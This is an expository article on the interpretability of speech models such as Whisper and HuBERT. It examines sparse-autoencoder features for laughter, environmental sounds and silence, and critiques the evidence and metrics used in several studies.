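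Negative activations are harder to interpret. Sadov found that neuron 0, the "m" neuron, had its lowest values on "m" as well as its highest, which is odd if a low value is supposed to mean that the sound is absent. The shape of GELU, the function that produces these values, may explain it. The function is

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As x rises from large negative values, the result first dips from near zero to a minimum of about −0.17, at x ≈ −0.75, and then climbs through zero at x = 0. Suppose a neuron's input goes from −3 to +2 when an "m" begins and back to −3 when it ends. It passes through the dip on the way up and again on the way down, so the lowest values occur at the edges of the "m". A faint "m" whose input only reached −0.75 would also give a minimum value.

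This would also explain why the values on either side of neuron 1's strong peaks were between −0.17 and −0.15, at the bottom of GELU's dip. If GELU produces that pattern automatically, it is weaker evidence against the neuron having a single meaning than Sadov thought. Reid's finding about "c" and "g" doesn't have this problem if both sounds produced positive activations.

### A search with everyday sounds

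Sadov's first SAEs gave results much like Reid's. Of six working features listed for one SAE on Whisper tiny, five respond to speech sounds and the other to "mic or mouth noise". An SAE on the much larger Whisper large-v3 also had features for speech sounds, along with one for noise at the start of a recording and a few for silence and pauses. Microphone noise and noise at the start of a recording are, again, to be expected in speech recordings.

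Following the Whisper-AT experiments, Sadov then trained an SAE on AudioSet and searched its features using Piczak's *ESC-50* (2015). In the post, Sadov mentions only "the middle block", but the file names in *FREUD* show that the model was Whisper large-v1 and the layer was block 16 of 32. (One training command in the instructions refers to Whisper tiny instead, which looks like a copying error.) The SAE worked on the residual stream, a vector of 1,280 numbers, and had at least 17,968 features, judging by the highest feature number Sadov mentions.

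This SAE used TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each frame rather than across a batch. Sadov had also tried the older L1 penalty on the same data, but those runs eventually produced invalid numbers.

Reid chose a neuron and looked for the sounds that activated it. Sadov usually worked in the other direction, uploading a clip, noting which features it activated most, and then checking whether other clips that activated those features contained the same kind of sound. Sadov found this more productive than trying feature numbers at random, and it probably is, since most features in a large dictionary will be unrelated to any given sound. But it doesn't show how many features respond to non-speech sounds, because nobody counted the features that didn't respond to them.

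Sadov listed eleven features. Two respond to silence or pauses, and the other nine are:

| Feature | Sounds that activate it, according to Sadov |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full-spectrum noise, particularly outdoors |
| 5098 | Laughter |
| 9077 | Keyboard clacking |
| 9823 | Bird and insect calls |
| 2641 | Coughing, laughter, sneezing |
| 10170 | Coughing and infant cries |
| 1750 | Animal bleating, human laughter, bird calls |
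| 5713 | Sirens, animal and infant cries |
| 17967 | Bells, buzzing, honking |

This SAE and the large-v3 SAE both use activations from block 16 of a large Whisper model, so model size probably doesn't explain why only one of the two lists includes laughter and sirens. The obvious explanation is the training audio. Sadov's code uses speech by default and loads AudioSet specifically for the sound-effects experiment, so the large-v3 SAE was presumably trained on audiobooks. However, the model versions and SAE designs also differed.

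The choice of audio also limits what Sadov could find. ESC-50 has 40 clips per class, and its classes cover animals, natural soundscapes, human non-speech sounds, household sounds and city noise, but not music. Church bells are about the closest class to music, so the absence of music features from Sadov's list isn't evidence that Whisper lacks them.

### Grouping by sound shape

Several of these features respond to sounds from very different sources. Feature 5713 responds to sirens, animals and babies, which belong to three separate ESC-50 categories. These sounds have a lot in common acoustically, however. Each usually has a clear pitch, which appears on a spectrogram as a stack of evenly spaced horizontal lines, and the pitch tends to slide up or down during the sound.

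Feature 1750 responds to bleating, laughter and many bird calls, which consist of short pitched bursts in quick succession. Feature 17967 responds to bells, buzzers and car horns, which are also pitched but mostly hold their pitch steady. Sadov published no acoustic measurements, so these descriptions are based on how such sounds usually look on a spectrogram. They suggest that the features group sounds more by their shape in time and frequency than by their source.

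Sirens and car horns provide some further support. Both are warning signals from vehicles, so a feature based on source or purpose should respond to both, but Sadov's list groups the siren with babies and the horn with bells. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had checked that feature 5713 does not activate for car horns.

Feature 10170 is harder to explain by acoustic similarity because it responds to both coughs, which are short and noisy, and babies' cries, which are long and pitched. Their most obvious similarity is that people make them. Feature 2641 responds to coughing, laughter and sneezing, which could be grouped by sound, since all three are sudden bursts of air, or by source, since all three come from people.

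A sound's shape is hard to separate from its source because the two tend to go together. Gygi's *Subcategorizing environmental sounds* points out that most harmonic sounds in everyday life come from living things or from signalling devices such as sirens and buzzers. In earlier work, Gygi and colleagues found that how people rate and sort environmental sounds followed acoustic properties, which varied along with the sounds' meanings. Feature 5713 might therefore track a sliding pitch, or it might track something like "a call for attention". A simple test would be to play Whisper a slide whistle played for fun, which has a sliding pitch but isn't a call for attention, and a smoke alarm that calls for attention with a constant beep. Sadov's post includes no such test.

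Whisper may group sounds by shape because it was trained on transcripts. Distinguishing a siren from a baby would do little to help it predict a transcript, as neither normally produces words. Distinguishing both from a vowel, which also has a sliding pitch, would help, and one feature for sliding, pitched sounds that aren't speech would be enough for that. This is speculation, however, and the mixture may come partly from the SAE. Sadov's 200-entry SAE had merged similar speech sounds, and a larger dictionary could do the same to sirens and babies. Sadov thought that other training settings would probably produce more clearly separated features.

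Other work suggests that mixed features are common in speech encoders. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs on seven audio encoders and examined which features carried the evidence for a sound's label. In CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions, the evidence was concentrated in about eight features on average. In the speech encoders, it was spread over larger sets of more polysemantic features. One would expect this if training on descriptions, unlike training on speech, rewards a network for distinguishing a siren from a crying baby.

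A model with mixed features can still tell sounds apart. Going by Sadov's descriptions, a crying baby should activate both features 5713 and 10170, a siren only 5713, and a cough only 10170. A linear probe that uses both features could separate all three sounds, even though neither feature is specific to one of them. This is how a probe can identify everyday sounds with high accuracy in a network where few single units match the labels. Laughter appears under three features, one apparently specific to it, so the network may represent a laugh with both a dedicated feature and shared ones.

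### How much the examples can establish

Sadov's list is good evidence that Whisper large contains directions that respond to laughter, keyboards and other non-speech sounds, but weak evidence of how well they do so, because Sadov chose the examples by hand and gave no scores. Listening to the clips that activate a feature most is mainly a check for false alarms, and only among the strongest activations. It doesn't measure how often the feature fails to respond to its sound. If feature 5098 responded to only ten of the 40 laughter clips in ESC-50, its top ten clips could still all be laughter, as they would be for a perfect laughter detector.

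Misses of this kind are a known problem with SAEs. Sadov mentions feature absorption, in which one feature takes over some of the cases that another should cover, leaving unexpected gaps in the second feature's coverage. For instance, a general feature for coughs, laughs and sneezes could stay inactive for certain laughs because a dedicated laughter feature already accounts for them. Listening only to the general feature's top clips would not reveal these gaps.

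Many entries in these dictionaries may also never activate. Sadov found many such dead features in the TopK SAE for Whisper tiny, despite an extra training term meant to prevent them. Sadov didn't report how many features are dead in the large-v1 SAE, so its size of at least 17,968 entries doesn't show how many sounds it distinguishes.

*ESC-50* warns that some of its source recordings had already been processed, mostly by cutting off part of the frequency range, in ways that may differ between classes. A feature that seems to respond to one kind of sound might therefore be responding partly to the missing frequencies. Whisper's resampling discards everything above 8,000 hertz, which would hide cut-offs above that frequency but not those below it. Even careful listeners will also sometimes misname a sound without its label. In a crowdsourced test, listeners identified the right class for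 only 81.3 per cent of ESC-50 clips.

Sadov reported no steering experiment on the background-sound features, so their descriptions are based only on the clips that activate them. Aparin and colleagues later searched for features that respond to laughter and other sounds, using scores that, unlike Sadov's descriptions, account for misses.

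## Does one feature stand for one sound?

*AudioSAE*, which Aparin and colleagues presented at the EACL language-technology conference in March 2026, includes this search for single features. Some features passed its test for laughter, sighing and sneezing, but none passed reliably for breathing or animal sounds. The test is easier to pass than it looks, but a sound can also fail even if the network has a very good feature for it.

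### Twenty-four dictionaries

Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers of Whisper small and of HuBERT base. The activations for training each SAE came from just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 45 per cent of it music, 40 per cent speech and 15 per cent other sounds. They held out two collections for testing, one of which was ESC-50.

The SAEs have 6,144 features, with about 50 active per frame. These settings were chosen after trying dictionaries four times as large and between 25 and 200 active features. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as accurately, though slightly less accurately for HuBERT when few features were active. Comparing reconstruction accuracy is a sensible way to choose an efficient SAE, but it doesn't test how well the features separate sounds. The larger dictionaries also had more features in use, some of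 which might have separated sounds that the smaller dictionaries merged.

Aparin and colleagues have also published SAEs for HuBERT large, Whisper large-v3 and a faster version of large-v3. Their detailed analysis covers only the two smaller models.

### How the label search works

For a label such as "laughter", a program first lists every feature that is active in clips with that label. For each of these features, it tries thresholds from the lowest activation to the highest in steps of 0.1. At each threshold it treats the clips above it as laughter and computes

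F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of laughter clips above the threshold, FP the number of other clips above it, and FN the number of laughter clips below it. The feature counts as a match for the label if F1 exceeds 0.5 at any threshold.

This test is easy to pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips contain laughter. A feature that exceeds its threshold on 60 of the laughter clips and 79 others has an F1 of 120 / (120 + 79 + 40), or 0.502. It passes, although it misses 40 per cent of the laughter clips and more than half of its detections are wrong. A feature that exceeds its threshold on 34 laughter clips and no others also passes, with an F1 of 0.507, although it misses two thirds of the laughter clips.

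The standard is even easier to meet for common labels. A feature that is active on every clip has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of clips with the label. That is 0.18 when a tenth of the clips contain laughter, but 0.5 when a third do. An F1 just above 0.5 is therefore much better evidence that a feature stands for a sound when the sound is rare.

Because the search covers so many features, some can also pass by chance. For example, a collection might have 50 clips, five of them laughter, and a dictionary might have 6,144 meaningless features that each exceed their threshold on five random clips. A feature passes if at least three of its five clips are laughter. The probability of that is about 0.5 per cent, so about 29 of the meaningless features would pass. If there were ten times as many clips of each kind, and each feature picked out 50 of them, practically none would pass.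 Testing the features on a second set of clips would expose such flukes, but the procedure Aparin and colleagues describe doesn't include this step.

### Which sounds passed

| Sound | Whisper small | HuBERT base |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Layers 1, 6 and 9 | Layers 1 to 6 |
| Sighing and sneezing | Within layers 1 to 7 | Within layers 1 to 7 |
| Whispering | None reported | Layers 1 to 5 |
| Breathing | Not reliably | Not reliably |
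| Animal sounds | Not reliably | Not reliably |

The best feature for whispering, number 6106 in HuBERT's fourth layer, had an F1 of 0.6. A feature would get this score if it detected 60 per cent of the whispered clips and 40 per cent of its detections were wrong. The score is much better than chance but well short of a dedicated whispering detector's.

The gaps between Whisper's laughter layers are more likely to come from the 0.5 cutoff than from the network losing information about laughter and then recovering it. Several layers may have features near 0.5, with only some of them passing. Layer 6 computes its vectors from layer 5's output alone, so anything layer 6 contains about laughter must already be in layer 5 in some form. Aparin and colleagues also trained each SAE separately, so one dictionary may have a laughter feature while the next spreads laughter over two or three entries.

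HuBERT passed the test for laughter at more layers than Whisper, and only HuBERT passed the test for whispering. Linear probes, however, indicate that Whisper represents human non-speech sounds better. In *Exploring the Adaptability of Large Speech Models to Non-Verbal Vocalization Task* (2025), Márquez Villacís, D'Asaro and colleagues froze both models and trained linear classifiers on a weighted average of each model's layers. Whisper small did better than HuBERT base on all five collections of sounds such as laughs, sighs and moans. On ASVP-ESD, which has 12 emotion labels and one for breath, Whisper small was right 62.0 per cent of the time and HuBERT base 52.5 per cent.

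The two studies used different labels, and many of the probe study's labels are for emotions rather than sounds. Still, the comparison suggests that an encoder can hold more information about non-speech sounds while having fewer single features that match them.

### Why did breathing and animal sounds fail?

Aparin and colleagues suggest that the network spreads its encoding of breathing and animal sounds over many features. Batra and colleagues provide some general support for this. They trained sparse networks to predict each layer of an encoder from the layer before. The sparse networks explained up to 99.8 per cent of the variation in the next layer, but in Whisper small, none of the connections they found between layers was specific to one class of sound. Neither result shows that breathing or animal sounds in particular are encoded this way, and there are simpler explanations for both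 failures.

"Animal sounds" is a very broad label. A barking dog, a cricket and a crow sound quite different, and an encoder could have a perfect feature for each without having one for all animals. If the label covers k equally common animals, a perfect feature for one of them has no false alarms but finds only 1/k of the clips. Its F1 is then

2 / (k + 1)

The score is 0.67 with two animals, 0.5 with three, and 0.18 with the ten animal classes of ESC-50. A perfect dog feature would therefore fail the search. Aparin and colleagues' captioning method, described below, labelled one feature "birds chirping", so at least one kind of animal may well have its own feature. For animals, the broad label seems a better explanation than a distributed code.

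Breathing has almost the reverse problem, because people breathe in recordings that nobody labels "breathing". Speakers inhale between phrases, and many people gasp after a laugh. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips have the breathing label, but 300 of the others contain an audible breath. A perfect breathing feature would find all 400, but the search would count 300 as false alarms. The feature's F1 would be 200 / (200 + 300), or 0.4, so it would fail.

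*Beyond Words* (2026), a paper on recognising non-verbal sounds in speech, notes that breathing, laughter, sighing and crying all involve the lungs and larynx and may sound alike. It proposes using this similarity to train a recogniser for crying, which is rarer, on plentiful examples of laughter and breathing. The similarity makes the label search harder, however, because a feature for rushing air would respond to sighs as well as breaths. Feature absorption could add to the problem if a sigh feature responded to the most audible breaths in place of the breathing feature.

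The search may also have lacked labelled clips of breathing. One of the training collections was VocalSound, and the copy published as *VocalSound audio 16k* has six labels: cough, laughter, sigh, sneeze, sniff and throat-clearing. Laughter, sighs and sneezes all passed, but breathing has no label. An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for a sound it rarely encounters, but this one can't have lacked breaths to learn from, because the training mix also included other collections of human non-speech sounds and thousands of hours of speech, which must contain a great many breaths.

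Low loudness could make the other problems worse, but it can't explain the failure alone, because sighs are also quiet and they passed. Loudness could matter because BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in a batch, so it could drop the weak activations from a faint breath if there are stronger ones elsewhere in the batch.

One could test these explanations by searching for each animal separately, marking every audible breath in the test clips and turning up the volume of the quiet ones. If the search still found no single feature for breathing, a classifier that combines features would show how widely the information is spread across them. Aparin and colleagues ran that kind of test on four properties of speech, but not on breathing or animal sounds. Others could run these tests with the published SAEs, although the functions listed with the code don't include the label search.

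There is also some evidence, from another kind of model, that a breath can have its own feature. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) reports features for laughter, stuttering and breaths in the language model that generates speech tokens for CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system. Representing breaths is more useful to a model that has to produce them than to one that transcribes speech, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to Whisper.

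### Naming features with a captioning model

Aparin and colleagues used captioning to describe sounds that had no label in their dataset. For each feature, their pipeline joins all the frames in which the activation exceeds 0.1 and cuts the result into two-second pieces. A captioning model describes each piece, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, combines the descriptions into one label. The resulting labels included "ringing alarms", "high-pitched beeping", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing".

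These are plausible features, and alarms and birdsong resemble sounds that Sadov found by ear in a larger Whisper model. But the pipeline has several biases. The test recordings were mostly speech, and all activations above 0.1 count equally. Aparin and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that responds strongly to a rare bell and weakly to much more common voices could get a speech label. The most frequent labels for both encoders were indeed about speech. The number of alarm or guitar labels is therefore a poor guide to how many such features exist.

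Joining the frames can also change the caption. A frame lasts 20 milliseconds, so if a feature is active only in isolated frames, a two-second clip consists of 100 fragments from different moments. Aparin and colleagues give the example of a feature for one vowel, whose clips contain many people making the same sound. The captioning model may describe this as a conversation. The joins could also cause errors, because an abrupt change 50 times a second may sound like a buzz. This matters most for a label such as "high-pitched beeping", and listening to the original recordings would show whether the beeping was there before the frames were joined.

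Captioning, like listening to a feature's top clips, gives no information about the alarms the feature missed. ESC-50 has classes for alarm clocks and chirping birds, so the label search could have scored at least two of the captioned features.

Two later studies checked their automatic labels more thoroughly. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language-model layers of Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model. They captioned whole clips rather than joined frames. To choose clips for each feature, they multiplied its average activation by the share of the clip in which it was active, so a clip with one brief spike ranked below one in which the feature stayed active. They kept only the 5,000 features whose top-ranked clips were most alike.

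They checked the labels by matching them by meaning to the sound categories of FSD50K, and got an F1 of 0.60. Choosing clips by average activation alone gave 0.42, and captioning the model's original units, without an SAE, gave 0.08. This F1 measures how well a set of names matches a set of categories, so it isn't comparable with the F1 in the label search. Experts also listened to the clips for 50 randomly chosen labels and rated the labels 4.29 out of 5 on average. These are good results, but they apply to features preselected for having similar clips, in layers after the speech encoder.

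Koriagin and colleagues tested whether a label helps predict which other sounds activate a feature. A model wrote each label from the feature's five strongest examples. In a second call, the model rated how well the label fitted weaker examples and examples from other features. The score was the probability that a true example gets a higher rating than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Labels for features that respond to text scored 0.921, but those for features that respond to audio scored only 0.653. Even this may be too high, because the same model wrote and scored the labels, and any systematic mistake could affect both steps. Aparin and colleagues did not check their labels for Whisper and HuBERT in this way, so those labels are best treated as suggestions of what to listen for.

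### Few features to detect a property, many to remove it

The label search tests one feature at a time. In another experiment, Aparin and colleagues asked how many features together encode a given property. The four properties were the speaker's gender, accent and emotion, and whether the speech was clean or noisy. For the last property, they used 2,500 recordings each of clean and noisy speech.

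They first trained a classifier on all the SAE features and ranked the features by their importance to it. They then rebuilt the encoder's activations from only the top k features and trained a new classifier on the rebuilt activations. For the two-class tasks, noise and gender, between 10 and 150 features were enough to capture most of the information. Accent and emotion, with five classes each, required 500 to 3,000.

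Then they did the reverse, removing the top features and checking whether a new classifier could still succeed with the rest. They had to remove about 2,000 features, nearly a third of the dictionary, to eliminate the information completely. They give this rough figure for the whole experiment and illustrate it with accents, so the number for noise may differ.

Simple arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Suppose background noise shifts each of 2,000 independent features by 0.3 standard deviations. One such feature is nearly useless and would sort clean from noisy recordings correctly only 56 per cent of the time. If m features are added together, the separation grows with the square root of m, and the accuracy is

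Φ(0.3 √m / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 features, the accuracy is already 93 per cent. But any other 100 would do just as well, so somebody could remove 1,900 of the 2,000 and still leave enough to reach 93 per cent. Real features are neither independent nor equally informative, but the principle is the same. A small set of features that detects noise need not be the only place where the network represents it.

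"Noisy speech" is also a condition rather than a single sound. It covers many kinds of background sound and affects nearly every frame of a recording, so it probably involves more features than a laugh does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many features Whisper uses for laughter.

The abstract of Aparin and colleagues' paper says that erasing a concept requires "removal of only 19-27% of features". These figures come from an experiment on spoken vowels and don't apply to laughter or environmental noises, although the abstract mentions both just before giving them. Five speakers pronounced the letters of the English alphabet, and the researchers removed features in order of how well each distinguished "A" from other vowels. After they had removed 1,152 features, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, a classifier could hardly recognise "A". It continued to recognise the other vowels fairly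 well until more than 27 per cent of the features had been removed.

Also, 19 per cent is not a small amount. The 1,152 features are about 23 times the number active in an average frame. Aparin and colleagues note that in SAEs for text models, removing tens of features can erase a concept such as gender or occupation.

The number of features that appear to hold a vowel also depends heavily on the classifier used to test for it. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was about as effective as removing more than 1,000 without it. The researchers prefer the higher figure because a regularised classifier may miss information that is still there. But they also report that the classifiers without regularisation were unstable, since there were more features than training examples.

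Detecting a vowel, by contrast, took only one or two SAE features, but one or two of HuBERT's original coordinates worked just as well. A single feature that detects a sound well is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has separated something the encoder had mixed together.

### Singing techniques and a laughter control

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) uses a different measure and examines wordless singing. It covers the speech encoders HuBERT base and WavLM, the sound tagger AST and the music encoder MERT, but not Whisper. The recordings came from VocalSet, in which 20 professional singers perform scales and other exercises on different vowels, using techniques such as vibrato and trills. The task was to identify which of ten techniques the singer was using.

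Although HuBERT was trained on audiobooks, a linear probe on its third layer identified the technique 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent for the best layer of AST. The researchers then averaged each recording into one vector and trained SAEs with 2,048 features on these averages. Accuracy hardly changed until very few features were active. For AST, it changed little with about 100 active features but fell sharply with 20.

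They also predicted measurements of the voice, such as pitch and loudness, from the SAE features. Completeness, a score that is higher when fewer dimensions are needed to predict a measurement, was higher for the SAE features than for the original activations, but the predictions were no more accurate. This suggests that SAEs gather information about a voice into fewer features, at least for the ten best-scoring measurements, the only ones reported. But as they acknowledge, some of this follows automatically from the method, because if an SAE preserves the same information with fewer active features, each one has to hold more of it.

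The study supports using SAEs on vocal sounds without words, but it doesn't test whether one feature stands for one sound. Every sung note has pitch and loudness, whereas a laugh or a cough is a brief event. Averaging over the whole recording also removes the timing needed to tell whether a feature responds to such an event.

The clearest single-feature result for laughter again comes from CosyVoice3, the speech generator that Koriagin and colleagues studied. When they increased one feature while the model was generating speech, the probability of laughter, as measured by a separate detector, rose from 0.015 to 0.791. Increasing one feature was therefore enough to produce laughter, but the increase was about 60 times the feature's usual scale, far outside its normal range. Laughter was also so rare beforehand that the experiment can't show whether the model needs this feature to produce it.

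## How are silence and pauses represented?

A pause often marks a comma or the end of a sentence, so the correct transcript can depend on silence, unlike laughter or a siren. Sadov's two dictionaries for large Whisper models include at least six features related to silence, pauses or the start of a recording. Most of these features' descriptions give a position relative to sound, such as "silence before speech", and none is simply "silence".

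### Four kinds of silence

The word "silence" covers at least four things here. Padding is digital silence, a run of samples that are exactly zero. In a quiet room, a microphone still picks up hiss, ventilation or distant traffic. A pause between words is short and usually contains the same room sound, perhaps with an echo or an intake of breath. The stretch before speech starts or after it ends may sound like a pause but has speech on only one side.

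Padding and a quiet room can look alike or different to Whisper, depending on the rest of the recording. A copy of Whisper's audio code on Hugging Face shows why. The code takes the base-10 logarithm of the energy in each cell of the spectrogram, with a lower limit of −10. If M is the highest value in the recording, the code then raises everything below M − 8 to M − 8. This limits the range to 80 decibels, as a documentation page, Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, explains. Finally, the code adds 4 and divides by 4. Unless the whole recording is extremely quiet, padding therefore gets the value

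(M − 4) / 4

Padding gets a value of −0.5 when M is 2 and −1 when M is 0, where the loudest point has a hundredth of the energy. An all-zero recording gets −1.5, because M is then −10 and the 80-decibel limit has no effect. So even before the first layer, the value of padding depends on the loudest sound in the recording. Room noise more than 80 decibels below the loudest point gets the same value as padding.

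*Moonshine* (2024), which introduces another speech recogniser, reports that Whisper was less accurate on short recordings when the zero padding was removed. The paper concludes that Whisper's training examples were all exactly 30 seconds long, so the cause may be the shorter input rather than the lack of zeros.

There is no sharp line between a pause and an ordinary gap in speech. Closing the lips for a "p", for example, can produce a brief silence inside a word. *SwanVoice* (2026), a speech-synthesis system, ignores gaps under 0.08 seconds when punctuating its training text. It puts a comma at gaps of 0.18 to 0.45 seconds and ends the sentence at longer ones. At Whisper's 50 frames a second, a comma-length pause lasts about 9 to 22 frames.

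### Features that mark a position

These are the six features, as Sadov described them after listening to the clips that activated them most:

| Dictionary | Feature | Where it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | 36618 | Silence before speech |
| Large-v3 | 87 | Start of speech after a period of silence |
| Large-v3 | 16226 | Noise at the start of a recording |
| Large-v3 | 7744 | Gaps between words where one would expect a comma |
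| Large-v1, trained on AudioSet | 6374 | Silence before a sound |
| Large-v1, trained on AudioSet | 7186 | Pause after a repeated sound |

Of the six features, feature 87 responds to speech and feature 16226 to noise, so neither is active in silence. The other four depend on what surrounds the silence. A frame just before somebody speaks may sound the same as one in an empty room, so a feature can distinguish them only with information from later frames. Whisper's encoder has this information because it processes the whole 30 seconds at once. Feature 7186 needs information from earlier frames because the sound must already have occurred more than once.

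The evidence suggests but doesn't establish that these features mark positions. In a collection of audiobooks, nearly every silence is close to speech, so a feature that responded to any silence would also have top clips with silence before speech. Its top clips would probably include pauses and endings too, which Sadov doesn't mention for feature 36618. A recording of an empty room would be a better test, because a general silence feature should stay active throughout, while a feature for silence before speech should stay inactive.

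Whisper tiny has similar units. Feature 17 in Sadov's 200-entry dictionary responds to boundaries between words, even when there is no silence between them. According to the notes in *FREUD*, neuron 1110 activates before pauses where a comma belongs. If that description is exact, the neuron responds while the speaker is still talking. It could depend on later frames, or on the way people tend to slow down and change pitch before a pause.

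Whisper's training encourages it to represent where pauses occur in two ways. Radford and colleagues trained the decoder to write a start time before each caption and an end time after it, to the nearest 20 milliseconds. Information about where speech starts and stops makes these times easier to predict. They also kept the punctuation in the transcripts, so the decoder had to learn to predict commas, and they treated a complete absence of commas as a sign that a transcript was machine-generated and should be removed.

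### Adding commas to a transcript

Sadov tested feature 7744 by multiplying its activation by 100 on one LibriSpeech recording. The altered vector replaced the original in the middle of the encoder, and the rest of the model then ran as usual, producing a transcript filled with commas.

In the notation for sparse autoencoders, the change to each frame's rebuilt vector is

x̂ ← x̂ + 99 · f₇₇₄₄ · d₇₇₄₄

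where f₇₇₄₄ is the feature's activation and d₇₇₄₄ is its column of W_dec. Where the activation is zero, the frame's vector doesn't change. The extra commas must therefore have come from frames where the feature was already at least slightly active, perhaps in gaps too short or too unlikely to get a comma normally. Later layers could also have spread the change to neighbouring frames.

The experiment shows that a feature active in gaps between words can affect the transcript, which is a good reason for an encoder trained on transcription to keep some silences. But the test used one recording and an activation far outside the normal range. Sadov didn't report setting the feature to zero to see whether the ordinary commas disappeared, so Whisper may not need this feature to write them. Multiplying other features by 100 would have shown whether commas are a common result of disturbing the encoder.

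The experiment also doesn't show whether feature 7744 responds to the pause or to the wording. People reading a book aloud tend to pause at the commas, so the two can't easily be separated using LibriSpeech. Whisper's encoder does contain some information about wording. Glazer and colleagues studied 153 cases in which Whisper's transcript followed the context rather than the sound, and found that disrupting parts of the encoder often corrected the error.

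Ordinary conversation would be a better test because, as SwanVoice notes, punctuation based on meaning often has little to do with actual pauses. For example, someone may stop to think in the middle of a phrase, where there is no comma, or rattle off a list without pausing at the commas. If feature 7744 responded in the first case but not the second, it would be a pause feature.

### The beginning and end of speech in HuBERT

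Models that don't write punctuation can also have features for speech boundaries. Aparin and colleagues found two in the eleventh layer of HuBERT base, which was trained without transcripts. Feature 3249 marks the beginning of speech and feature 3081 marks the end.

Features that mark the start or end of a sound were identified with averaged spectrograms. The candidates were the five features whose activation frequency in speech most exceeded that in music and other sounds. For each feature, one second of spectrogram centred on each active frame was cut from the recordings with the highest activations, and the cut-outs were averaged cell by cell. Most of the energy in the average should be to the right of centre if the feature marks a start, because the sound comes afterwards, and to the left if it marks an end. Similar features were found in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper.

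The paper's main text calls these boundaries of speech, but its appendix calls them word boundaries. A strongly one-sided average fits the start of speech after a pause better than word starts in general, because most words in running speech have no silence before them. The half-second before such a word would usually contain the previous word, so the average would have energy on both sides.

Aparin and colleagues concluded that the features are strongly specific to speech. But speech starts and stops many times in a recording, while music may play without a break, so a feature that responds to the start of any sound could also be active more often in speech. Playing isolated barks and door knocks to HuBERT would help distinguish these two explanations.

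Averages can also suggest a pattern that individual recordings don't follow. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, averaged the frame vectors of words of equal length and projected them onto two dimensions. In all ten trained models, including HuBERT and Whisper base, the average moved around a near-complete circle from the start of a word to its end. An untrained HuBERT also produced a rough circle. But when the researchers used the circles to find boundaries between individual words, the trained HuBERT had an F1 of up to 66.0 per cent and the untrained one no more than 16.5. Aparin and colleagues did check their two features against the waveform of an example recording, but they gave no score over many recordings.

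The circles are also evidence that HuBERT represents word boundaries without relying on silence, as Sadov's feature 17 suggests for Whisper tiny. An SAE feature has a single direction, so it could be active on only part of a circle. A "beginning of word" feature, for example, might be active on one arc of a circle that tracks the whole word. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### What a silent frame contains

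A frame recorded in silence need not have a vector that contains only information about silence, because attention brings in information from other frames. For frame t, an attention head computes a weighted sum

Σ a_ts · V h_s

over all frames s, where h_s is the vector of frame s, V is a learned matrix and a_ts is the share of attention that frame t gives to frame s. The shares always add up to 1, so a silent frame has to take information from somewhere. It may take it from other silent frames, but it can also take it from speech.

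In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid traced attention through the layers of Whisper tiny for a recording in which the speech ended at about frame 500, ten seconds in. Frames up to that point attended mostly to their neighbours, while all later frames attended back to the end of the speech. The later frames therefore had access to information about how the speech ended, although their part of the recording was empty.

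Reid's replacement experiment used a different kind of silent vector, made by running the encoder on padding alone. Reid used these vectors to delete the first two words of a recording, and also put them in positions 150 to 175, which cover 3 to 3.5 seconds. The words "hot questions" disappeared from the middle of the sentence. The printed transcript also lacks the preceding word, "answer", which Reid doesn't mention. The decoder evidently got no words from the replaced stretch, although Whisper sometimes writes text when the entire window is silent. But the encoder had no speech to attend to when it produced these vectors. Vectors from a pause in the same recording might contain traces of the surrounding words, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with them.

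Experiments on HuBERT provide direct evidence that silent frames can hold information about the speaker. In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) added silence to recordings, equal to a tenth of each recording's original length. They divided HuBERT's output into the silent part and ten speech parts, and trained classifiers to identify the speaker from one part at a time. With the silence at the front, the classifiers were 49.9 per cent accurate on the silent part and between 33.7 and 41.6 per cent accurate on the speech parts. With the silence at the end, accuracy on the silent part was 53.6 per cent, again higher than on any speech part.

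The inserted silence contained no voice, so the information about the speaker must have come from other frames. Adding silence at the front also reduced the accuracy of the first speech part from 41.8 to 33.7 per cent. Feng and colleagues took this as evidence that silent frames gather speaker information from the others. Silent frames may have more room for this information because they have no speech sound to represent. Attention patterns in an earlier speech network make it plausible that silent frames draw information from speech frames. Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, found one attention head in which silent frames attended to speech, and others in which all frames attended to silence or avoided it.

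In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that a single frame's vector in HuBERT and two similar encoders contains information about the previous, current and next speech sounds. They proposed that information about each position is kept separate, in its own set of directions roughly at right angles to the others. They didn't study silence, but the same arrangement would make "silence before speech" easy to represent, as silence in the "current" directions together with speech in the "next" ones.

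This makes "silence detector" a risky name for a feature. A feature active only in silent frames might represent the speaker's voice, the end of the last word or the approach of the next one. Attention to silent frames is just as ambiguous. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) describes a detector for Parkinson's disease, built on Whisper small, that attends mostly to low-energy stretches of audio. The researchers cite earlier studies in which pauses and breathing showed signs of the disease. The detector may be picking up those signs, but it could also be using information about the speech that Whisper has stored in the quiet frames.

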